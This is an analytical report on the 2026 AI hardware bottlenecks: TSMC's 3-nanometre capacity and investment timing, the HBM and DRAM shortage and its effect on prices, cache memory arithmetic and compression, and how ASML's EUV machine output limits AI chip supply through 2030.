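The customers can close the gap by guaranteeing to pay the foundry $10 billion if demand collapses. The foundry's loss would then shrink to $5 billion and its break-even probability would fall to 33 percent. At even odds, it would gain $2.5 billion on average and the customers would still gain $15 billion. Chiam and colleagues say that the AI laboratories' long-term commitments to buy computing power let TSMC see demand several years ahead. But a commitment to rent servers from a cloud company doesn't oblige a laboratory to pay TSMC for an idle fab.

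When Nvidia can't get the dies for a B200, it loses a sale worth about $32,000 by Epoch AI's estimates, while TSMC loses less than $1,000 of wafer revenue and whatever it would have earned from packaging. TSMC therefore bears the risk of building a fab, even though its customer earns most of the profit when the fab is full.

TSMC could charge much more, which would increase G and make more fabs worth building, but it has chosen not to. Wei said in July that customers couldn't survive price increases of four or five times. That is probably true of phone makers but less so of Nvidia, because at four times the current price, the dies in a B200 would still cost less than an eighth of what the chip sells for. Holding prices down protects TSMC's relationships with its customers but weakens its incentive to expand.

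Demand could well weaken. In October, Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, pointed to higher funding costs and to AI laboratories slowing the development of new models. He said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would be affected quickly if the biggest buyers cut back for such reasons. TSMC would by then be committed to nearly 20 building projects.

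The example leaves out competition, which encourages a foundry to build more capacity. If a foundry leaves its customers short of wafers for years, they have a reason to help its rivals. Wei says that he considers competitors in every investment decision and that TSMC doesn't want to "leave food on the table for others".

### Whether TSMC invested too late

Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC was "caught flat-footed". They point out that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital expenditure didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC's own totals support this. It spent $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, including $101 billion from 2023 onwards, which leaves about $66 billion for 2021 and 2022, or $33 billion a year. In 2023 and 2024, as demand for AI chips was taking off, it spent only about $30 billion a year, roughly a tenth less.

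TSMC defends its careful planning on the grounds that mistakes are so expensive. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" about it too, and that careless spending on this scale would be a "big disaster" for the company. He had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies about their use of AI and checking their finances before TSMC committed to the larger budget.

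This argument has some merit. The rest of TSMC's business was weak in those years, and Wei says its markets outside AI did not bottom out until 2025. AI accelerators still brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue that year. To have enough N3 capacity in 2026, TSMC would have had to expand a node used mainly for phones and PCs during a slump in both, for AI customers who hadn't yet moved to it.

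But TSMC kept underestimating demand even after it had decided that the boom was real, which caution doesn't explain. In January it forecast revenue growth of close to 30 percent for 2026. It had raised the forecast to slightly above 40 percent by July and to 44 percent by October. An analyst on the July call recalled that TSMC had recently shown 3- and 5-nanometre capacity growing by about 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that its plans were now bigger. When another analyst suggested that demand for the most advanced wafers was 30 to 50 percent above supply, Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big".

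On balance, TSMC did expand later than its customers needed, but the charge of bad management is less convincing. A company facing the payoffs in the example would build less than its customers wanted even if it knew the exact odds. The delay has mainly hurt companies that wanted more chips. TSMC's profits have hardly suffered, and its gross margin rose from 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

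Wei now expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he doesn't rule out a dip before then. New N2 capacity should ease the N3 shortage, because phone makers that move to N2 free N3 wafers for other customers. TSMC expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. However, accelerators will also move to N2, as AMD's MI400 has begun to do, and the shortage could then shift to N2.

### Converted lines and rival factories

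The quickest way to get more N3 wafers is to use existing fabs differently. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to N3 and moving some production steps to fabs with spare capacity. SemiAnalysis expected N3 lines to run at over 100 percent of rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Wei has said that TSMC can raise its productivity by 1 or 2 percent by using AI in its fabs. At 1.6 million N3 wafers a year, that would add 16,000 to 32,000 wafers, about as many as phone makers would release by giving up 5 percent of theirs.

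TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips on its 5-nanometre family of processes, so converting a line to 3 nanometres may increase the supply of Rubin chips but reduce the supply of Blackwells. TSMC hasn't said how many wafers it has gained through conversion, and in October it still said demand exceeded supply.

Designers can also look for another foundry. Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC at the leading edge. Chiam and colleagues see some momentum at Samsung, which has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips and a place in Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. The US government supports Intel and may view American companies that use Intel's fabs favourably.

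Neither company can provide a quick substitute, because changing foundry means reworking the chip's design. Wei estimates that preparing and designing a product takes two to three years, and ramping up production another one to two. On that estimate, a designer that chose a new foundry in late 2026 would have to wait until sometime between late 2029 and late 2031 for large volumes. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, but Tesla is also having AI5 and AI6 made at TSMC, which suggests that he is at least partly right.

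More money would do little to shorten this delay. Samsung forecast that its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 would rise more than 780 percent, so it can afford to build. It needs time with customers and proof that its process works for their chips. Designs already under way at Samsung could ease the shortage sooner than Wei's timetable implies, but probably only for the few customers that started early.

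The most ambitious alternative is Terafab, a chipmaking complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas. Musk announced it in March 2026. Its first phase is an investment of more than $16.8 billion in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, according to Infobae's *TSMC confirma conversaciones para colaborar con el proyecto de chips* (2026). Musk is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). He has acknowledged considerable uncertainty about these dates.

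That would be very fast for a newcomer. Intel joined the project in April and should contribute expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging, which could save the newcomer some of the work. But SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework, according to a SpaceX filing described in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). They still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending.

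TSMC is also interested in Terafab. In June Wei only wished Musk the best, but in October he confirmed that the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. He said TSMC would have to run any fab it took part in. Musk had said that TSMC might sublease part of the complex but nothing more, and he still intends Terafab to operate its own facilities. An agreement could give TSMC the factory space it most lacks. TSMC has also sent teams to Texas to look at other sites.

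The $16.8 billion for Terafab's first phase is roughly what TSMC budgets for three months of 2026. If Musk keeps to his schedule, Terafab will start volume production after at least three of TSMC's four new N3 fabs are due to open.

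## The memory shortage

Every accelerator needs HBM as well as processor dies, and in 2026 SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron couldn't make enough of it. HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The same three companies make most of the world's DRAM, so the shortage soon reached products unrelated to AI.

### Why memory limits the speed of writing

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from HBM, because the memory on the processor itself is far too small to hold them. Bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory in a second, therefore caps the speed of a single request:

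tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second from memory. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of them to produce each token, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds, so one request can get at most about 206 tokens a second. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues measured 6.44 milliseconds per token for this model and chip when the text was short, or 155 tokens a second, three quarters of the limit. *How To Scale Your Model*, a guide to running large models, calls this kind of limit a reasonable estimate in many cases, usually within a factor of 1.5.

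The arithmetic units are nearly idle while the chip reads parameters from memory. Each parameter takes up two bytes and needs only two operations, or one FLOP per byte, but an H100 could do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. This imbalance has grown from 139 FLOP per byte on Nvidia's V100 to 312 on the B200, according to *PAT* (2025).

Operators make better use of the chip by batching, or reading the parameters once and using them for many users' requests. But each request also has its own data, which can't be shared with the others. Speculative decoding speeds up responses for individual users. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its parameters once instead of once per token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reports that this can make generation up to twice as fast.

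### The key-value cache

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to find which parts of the earlier text matter to them, and the values to take information from those parts. The chip would waste a great deal of work if it recomputed these lists for every new token, so it stores them in the key-value cache. The size of the cache for one request is

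bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. Heads are parts of a layer that look through the text in parallel. For Llama-3.1-70B, MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* multiplies 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 and gets 327,680 bytes per token. The parameters of this model take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves 52 of the 192 gigabytes on a B200 for caches:

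| Length of text | Cache for one request | Requests that fit on one B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 2.7 GB | 19 |
| 32,768 tokens | 10.7 GB | 4 |
| 131,072 tokens | 42.9 GB | 1 |

The chip also has to read the whole cache for each new token. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each token of text adds 131,072 bytes to the cache, which should add 0.00004 milliseconds to the time for each new token. Kübler and colleagues measured 0.000044 milliseconds. With 125,000 tokens of text, the cache is as large as the model, and the speed falls from 155 tokens a second to 84.

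Newer chips have more memory and read it faster, but capacity and read speed have grown at roughly the same rate. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 with its memory full needs 24 milliseconds per token. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of technical notes, gives about 15 milliseconds for Rubin, which has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 20 terabytes a second. A larger memory mainly lets each chip serve more requests at once, or longer ones.

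### Three wafers' worth of memory for one

Each HBM stack has eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis made the N3 forecasts, gives figures for HBM4, the version in Rubin, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. A stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge and has 2,048 data lines, each making about 10 billion transfers a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. The same length of edge would fit only 64 or 128 lines of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in servers, and they would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. HBM is therefore 20 to 40 times as fast for the same length of edge, which is scarce on a processor.

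This speed requires more wafer area. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, that HBM4 could need nearly four times as much, and that its successor will need even more. The vertical connections and the circuits for all those data lines take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking also makes failures more likely. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of being sound and bonding properly, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks would work but only 89 percent of twelve-layer ones. Nvidia and others also want HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second per line, which the manufacturers have found hard to achieve with acceptable yields.

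SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9 percent of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. At three to four times the wafer area per bit of other DRAM, HBM would take 22 to 28 percent of the wafers.

Accelerators that used ordinary DRAM would get up to four times as many bits from each wafer, but Patel points out that their arithmetic units would spend most of their time waiting for data. He thinks Anthropic could already offer its Opus 4.6 model at a quarter or a fifth of the price by running it at half the speed, and that it doesn't because nobody wants a slow model. This is a guess, since nobody has really tested the market for slower models. If he's wrong, slower and cheaper memory could be used more for work that runs overnight.

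### The shortage of 2026

Each generation of accelerator needs more HBM than the last. Rubin has 50 percent more than the B200, and Nvidia planned to roughly quadruple Rubin's amount for Rubin Ultra. AMD is increasing HBM by 50 percent between its MI350 and MI400, while Google and Amazon are moving from eight-layer stacks to twelve. AI servers need more ordinary DRAM too. Nvidia's Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

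Cloud companies were meanwhile buying memory for general-purpose servers, and DRAM makers shifted production towards all these customers. TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). By late February it expected 90 to 95 percent, as Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports. The table combines its estimates:

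| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +45 to 50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +90 to 95% (forecast) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about +80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about +40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10 to 15% (forecast) |

The figures for the second and third quarters come from IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, which puts the fourth-quarter rise at about 20 percent. The lower forecast is in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

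The first four price rises compound to about a sevenfold increase in a year, which probably overstates what buyers paid. The industry's revenue rose slightly less than fivefold, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, even though the amount sold also grew. Revenue also includes HBM, whose buyers had fixed their prices in advance, and long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases.

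### When ordinary memory became as profitable as HBM

Until 2025, manufacturers had a clear reason to make HBM. In the second quarter of that year, the HBM3e generation cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). What matters to the manufacturer is revenue per wafer:

revenue per wafer = price per bit × bits per wafer

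HBM sold for four times as much per bit as DDR5, but a wafer yielded only a third as many bits, so a wafer of HBM brought in about a third more revenue. DDR5 prices therefore had to rise by only a third to close the gap, and contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by more than that in the last quarter of 2025 alone. TrendForce had predicted in October that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM from the start of 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on conventional DRAM had approached or even exceeded those on contracted HBM.

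To get more HBM, accelerator designers would now have to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory, probably in the contracts for 2027. They can afford to, since a B200 contains about $2,900 of memory and sells for about $32,000. Doubling the price of HBM would add about 9 percent to the chip's price if Nvidia passed on the increase. HBM prices appear to be catching up with those of ordinary memory. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026 with HBM included, and by less with HBM excluded.

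Phone makers are much less able to absorb the higher prices. Patel estimated in March that the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in an iPhone, which used to cost Apple about $50, would cost about $150 at the new prices. Cheap phones have lower margins, and memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Analysts in Asia told SemiAnalysis that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of low-end and mid-range models. Patel expected world phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026, a drop of 27 percent. In a written forecast that month, his firm expected a smaller drop of 10 to 15 percent in shipments of consumer devices. TrendForce expects phone production to keep shrinking in the fourth quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. PC makers keep buying DRAM even though higher costs are hurting laptop sales, because they expect supply to stay tight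 in 2027.

Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. Used for HBM, the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits, or 20 to 27 percent of that demand. A 10 percent fall in shipments would provide 8 to 11 percent, and SemiAnalysis believes the manufacturers had already allowed for a fall of that size in their plans.

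### Why high prices brought so little new capacity

TSMC held its prices down during the N3 shortage, which weakened its incentive to build more capacity. Memory makers let their prices rise sharply, but supply still responded slowly. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix shipped only a few percent more bits than in the previous quarter, and Micron shipped about 4 percent fewer.

Patel traces the delay to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and decided not to build new fabs. He says his firm had argued since 2024 that reasoning models would write longer texts, need larger caches and use more memory. By his account, that demand took about a year to affect prices, and manufacturers took another three to six months to begin building. A fab takes two years to build, so he expects no significant new fabs until late 2027 or 2028. Patel has reason to emphasise the forecasts that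 came true, but the building time is hard to dispute.

In the meantime, Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix are getting more output from their existing sites. Manufacturers are also moving to finer processes, which put more bits on each wafer. TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing but says the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027 as more capacity goes to servers.

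To adapt to the shortage, Nvidia is considering eight layers instead of twelve in each HBM stack for Rubin Ultra, according to IT之家. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same number of DRAM dies would supply 50 percent more chips. Since a stack's bandwidth depends on its data lines and not its height, total bandwidth across all the chips could also rise by half. Nvidia would need 50 percent more processor dies and packaging to build the extra chips, and each bit of memory would cost 10 to 20 percent more.

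### Smaller numbers in the cache

Software can reduce the memory each request needs. The simplest way is to store each number in the cache in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the cache. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has offered this for some time. When Kübler and colleagues at Amazon and Red Hat tested it on H100s, accuracy at finding one detail in a text of 128,000 tokens fell from 91 percent to 13 percent, because the chip lost precision when it added up very many 8-bit products. Their fix brought accuracy back to 89 percent. With the fix, the loss on reasoning tests was at most one or two points.

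The gain in speed was smaller than the saving in memory because the chip still had to read the parameters, which took up as much space as before. Llama-3.1-8B produced 14.9 percent more tokens a second when handling eight requests at a time, each with about 20,000 tokens of text. Storing the parameters in 8 bits as well greatly increases capacity. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama on a B200, halving both would raise the number of full-length requests that fit from one to five. But an operator can make that saving only once, and many already have.

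Google's TurboQuant goes further. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, first rotate each list of numbers at random. Whatever the original numbers were, the rotated ones follow a known distribution, so the software can round them to a small set of values prepared in advance. A variant spends one extra bit on correcting the bias that rounding introduces. For a list scaled to length one, with b bits per number, the average squared error of the basic method is at most

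2.7 ÷ 4^b

and they prove that no method can guarantee less than 1 ÷ 4^b for every possible list. Each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter, so even a perfect method could save only about 0.7 bits per number at the same guaranteed error. Methods that exploit regularities in real caches may do better, but not by rounding arbitrary numbers more cleverly.

Zandieh and colleagues ran their experiments on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.06 on a set of long-text tasks with a 3.5-bit cache, the same as with the full 16-bit cache. With a 2.5-bit cache, it scored 49.44.

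Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) made larger claims in *TurboQuant*, a Google blog post from March. They wrote that the method made the cache at least six times smaller, worked at 3 bits without loss of accuracy, and sped up one step of the calculation as much as eightfold. But going from 16 bits to 3 makes the cache only 5.3 times smaller, not six. The eightfold speed-up was for 4-bit numbers against 32-bit ones, and most systems already use 16 bits or fewer.

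After the post, Samsung's shares fell nearly 5 percent and SK Hynix's fell 6 percent, according to *Google’s TurboQuant breakthrough is rattling memory chip stocks* (2026). Schussler's *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt* reported at the time that some analysts argued cheaper processing would increase demand for memory. The paper had already been public for eleven months. In the following quarter, DRAM contract prices rose about 80 percent.

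Red Hat engineers Kurtić, Goin and Marques then tested the method on harder tasks and larger models, with 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* found that the 4-bit version let a server hold up to 3.4 times as much text as a 16-bit cache but lost one to four points on most tests. The 3-bit version lost up to 20 points on difficult mathematics and programming. In the main speed tests, all versions reached only 66 to 80 percent of the 16-bit cache's output, because the chip had to expand the compressed numbers before using them. Compression did shorten waits when memory ran out. During a sudden burst of requests to a 70-billion-parameter model, the slowest users waited about 17 seconds for a first token with a 16-bit cache, under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant and about 1.3 seconds with the 8-bit cache.

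Some of that slowness comes from immature software. AMD claims that its own version runs up to 3.6 times as fast as the one in vLLM, and recommends 4 bits for production. But a chip vendor's recommendation isn't evidence that anyone runs it at scale, and Google has published no plan to use TurboQuant in its products, according to TechInformed's *google publishes turboquant to ease ai memory strain*. Researchers have proposed well over 100 ways to compress the cache, according to The Kaitchup's *TurboQuant* (2026), but most programs that run models include very few of them. The evidence for a practical gain is strongest for the 8-bit cache, although it too was tested on benchmark requests, not a company's live traffic.

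### Shorter contexts

Halving the text that a model has to keep in view also halves the cache. Some released models limit how far back certain layers look. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the limit is 128 tokens, so the cache for those layers stops growing after that point. Each additional token of text slows this model about a fifth as much as it slows Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has designed its models to store keys and values in compressed form.

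AI agents carry a growing record of their work from one step to the next, and TrendForce counts longer contexts among the reasons that DRAM demand keeps rising. *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* (Rana, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for AMD's chips to handle such long records by compressing the cache that holds them to 4 bits and moving the parts not in use from HBM to the server's ordinary DRAM. This frees HBM, the scarcest memory, but the server then needs more DDR5, which is also in short supply.

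## Lithography machines and the limit on chips by 2030

N3 wafers and memory wafers come from different factories, but both need EUV machines for their finest layers. ASML will build only about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. Patel argued in March 2026 that by 2028 or 2029 these machines would limit the supply of AI chips more than anything else. He estimated that all the EUV machines in the world in 2030 could print enough chips each year for about 200 gigawatts of data centres, if they printed nothing else.

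### How an EUV machine prints a wafer

The light source drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the tin into the right shape, and the third makes it emit light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per machine, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A flaw in the coating or a slight error in a mirror's curve spoils the pattern.

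The photomask and the wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions while the light scans one field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts to the next field. Patel puts the acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. A wafer holds about 80 fields. At 75 wafers an hour, the average he uses, the machine has 48 seconds per wafer, or about 0.6 seconds per field.

A wafer made on a 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, of which 20 use EUV. Between EUV rounds, other machines deposit, etch and clean dozens of times. The new layer then has to line up with the old ones to within about 3 nanometres. Errors from the separate parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometre.

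### Why output rises slowly

Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and mirrors come from Europe. Patel recalls that ASML counts more than ten thousand suppliers in total. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months.

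The German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors. Each machine needs 18, so ASML needs about 1,170 for its 2026 output, which is too few for mass production but more than a small workshop could make. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, all of them highly specialised, and he said in March that the company had not tried to expand on a large scale. *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026) reports that ASML named Zeiss's capacity as the limit on its output in its annual report for 2025. By July 2026 Zeiss had opened the first new building at its Oberkochen site, four years after breaking ground.

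In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that the company's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor (Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026)). His statement and the annual report can both be right, because Zeiss expanded between the two, though he had an obvious reason to reassure investors. Patel's point about labour is harder to dismiss, because new buildings still need trained staff.

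If Fouquet is right, the limit is now ASML's assembly halls. The company said in July that it could raise output without new cleanroom space, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It has started building a second campus, but won't finish the first phase until 2029. Until then, it mainly has to get each machine through the existing halls faster. Making 30 percent more machines a year in the same space would leave 23 percent less time for each one. A second 30 percent increase would leave 41 percent less time than in 2026.

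ASML was also slow to see the need. Patel says the AI laboratories know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each supplier further down the chain plans for less again. Like TSMC, ASML has kept its prices low for a company without competitors, and Patel says it has never raised a machine's price by more than the machine improved. It now asks for down payments that its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. These shift some of the risk of expansion from ASML to its customers.

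### From machines to gigawatts

Patel starts with the wafers that go into one gigawatt of Rubin systems, and counts each exposure of a whole wafer on an EUV machine as one pass:

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic and DRAM | 176,000 | about 5 | 0.9 million |
| All | 231,000 | | 2 million |

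The second row combines 6,000 logic wafers with 170,000 DRAM wafers. Patel gives only the total of about 2 million passes, so the average of five comes from subtracting the passes for the 3-nanometre wafers and dividing the rest among the wafers in this row. Memory therefore accounts for nearly half of the EUV passes needed to make an AI chip.

A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes

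75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Two million passes would then take 3.4 machines a full year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. At his price of $300 million to $400 million each, these machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. Khaleej Times gives a price of $200 million per machine, which would widen the gap. Chip buyers could easily afford more expensive machines, so Patel expects time and skilled labour to limit supply more than money does.

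Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the time of the interview. Patel expected ASML to ship 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that is enough to make chips for 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by then, about a quarter of that output. Patel thinks that is feasible for one company, but he expects Anthropic and Google to need about as much each, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year for data centres in space. Together these amounts come to 256 gigawatts a year.

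### The same sum with ASML's newer plans

Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML's output to only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade. In July, however, ASML (2026) said it planned to increase its annual capacity from around 65 standard EUV machines to about 85 for 2027, a 30 percent rise, and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to 110.

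The table uses 275 as the number of older machines and fills in Patel's figures for 2028 and 2029 by assuming steady growth. ASML hasn't published plans for 2029 and 2030, so the last two columns show what happens if output stays at 110 or keeps growing by 30 percent a year.

| | Patel's estimate | ASML's plans, then level | ASML's plans, then 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
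| 2027 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2028 | 87 | 110 | 110 |
| 2029 | 93 | 110 | 143 |
| 2030 | 100 | 110 | 186 |
| All machines at the end of 2030 | 705 | 755 | 864 |
| Gigawatts a year | about 200 | about 215 | about 245 |

ASML's plans to build machines faster add little, because machines stay in use for many years and so one year's output is small next to the number already installed. Khaleej Times reports that ASML is considering making perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028. If ASML kept up that output through 2030, the extra machines would add about 10 gigawatts a year.

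These totals also overstate what could be produced in 2030, because a machine shipped in December would print no chips that year. If output stayed at 110 machines a year, chipmakers would start 2030 with 645 machines, enough for about 185 gigawatts of chips a year. Many of the chips printed in 2030 would not be running in data centres until 2031.

### How much would be left for AI

Patel acknowledges that AI won't get every EUV machine, since phones, PCs, ordinary servers and their memory need EUV too. AI's share was small until recently. Epoch AI estimated that AI accounted for about 12 percent of advanced logic dies in 2025.

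The share is now much larger. Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips for them would occupy 70 machines, about a quarter of those installed at the time. This estimate is rough because many of the chips are Blackwells, which need a different mix of wafers, and because it leaves out other countries.

If AI still had a quarter of the machines in 2030, it would get about 54 gigawatts a year, based on the middle column of the table. That is roughly what Altman wants for OpenAI alone. With half the machines it would get 108 gigawatts, and with three quarters it would get 162. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take 86 percent of N3 wafers in 2027, which makes a large share plausible for that node, but N2 and ordinary DRAM also use many machines. For 2030, a share of half or somewhat more seems a better guess than Patel's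 upper limit, and it would require phone and PC makers to give up much of their capacity.

### Faster machines and finer ones

Patel leaves out improvements in machine speed to keep the calculation simple, which probably makes his total too low. ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000, which shortens each exposure. Output would less than double, because loading, aligning and moving a wafer take as long as before. If exposure took 30 seconds (an invented figure) of the 48 spent on each wafer, doubling the power would cut the time per wafer to 33 seconds and raise output from 75 wafers an hour to 109. A fleet of 700 such machines could then supply about 290 gigawatts a year instead of 200.

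Upgrades to machines already in fabs matter most in the next few years. Making 275 machines 10 percent faster adds as much capacity as 27 new machines, or five months of ASML's output in 2026. Chipmakers are buying these upgrades. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose 19 percent in the third quarter, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026).

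Chipmakers can also try to use fewer passes. TSMC did this when it replaced the first version of N3 with N3E, which has far fewer EUV layers. Later nodes may need more passes, so the figure of 20 may not hold for chips made in 2030.

ASML's newest machines, called high-NA, gather light over a wider range of angles and print finer patterns. They can sometimes print in one pass a pattern that takes a standard machine several. They cost about $400 million each, and ASML counts them separately from the 65 standard machines. Intel already uses them for some layers of a PC processor, with the same yields as standard machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But Jacob reports that Samsung plans to start mass production with them by 2028 and TSMC only by 2030. Since TSMC makes most of the processors for AI, high-NA machines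 will probably add little to the supply of AI chips before the end of the decade.

### Going back to older nodes

Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength, and printing the finest layers in several steps. Patel's interviewer suggested that TSMC's older fabs could add another 50 or 100 gigawatts of chips this way. He noted that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and that a Blackwell chip does only about three times as many.

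Patel replied that operations per second understate the gap. Large models run on many chips at once, and DeepSeek used 160 to serve its customers. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and at about a tenth of that between racks. An older node fits less circuitry on each chip, so more of the data has to move over the slower links between chips and racks. He pointed out that at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell systems run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, although their arithmetic is only two or three times as fast.

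That comparison is weaker evidence against old nodes than it looks, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same family of processes and nearly all the difference between them comes from design and networking. Patel concedes that a new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements, though not all. He also accepts that companies may turn to old nodes if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

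Memory is a more serious obstacle. A 7-nanometre accelerator still needs HBM, and by Patel's figures the memory for one gigawatt requires about 1.5 EUV machines. Moving all the logic to DUV would therefore save only about 2 of the 3.5 machines. With the same memory per gigawatt, the switch would increase computation per EUV machine only if the older chips did more than 43 percent as much computation per gigawatt as Rubin.

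The older fabs aren't idle either. TSMC already shares capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes, so new orders for 7-nanometre chips could leave less of that shared capacity for N3. Buying more DUV machines would also take time. ASML planned to make around 130 immersion machines, the most advanced type of DUV, in 2026 and to increase output at the same rate as for EUV. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) lists both kinds among the machines ASML expects to be short of.

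### ASML's warning and TSMC's confidence

Fouquet told shareholders in April that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". On 14 October the company said it would not be able to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026). Fouquet said two increases of 30 percent would not be enough. Customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and sometimes 2030, but ASML was not yet accepting them. Dassen said the company didn't want to sell everything to its first few customers and then turn another away.

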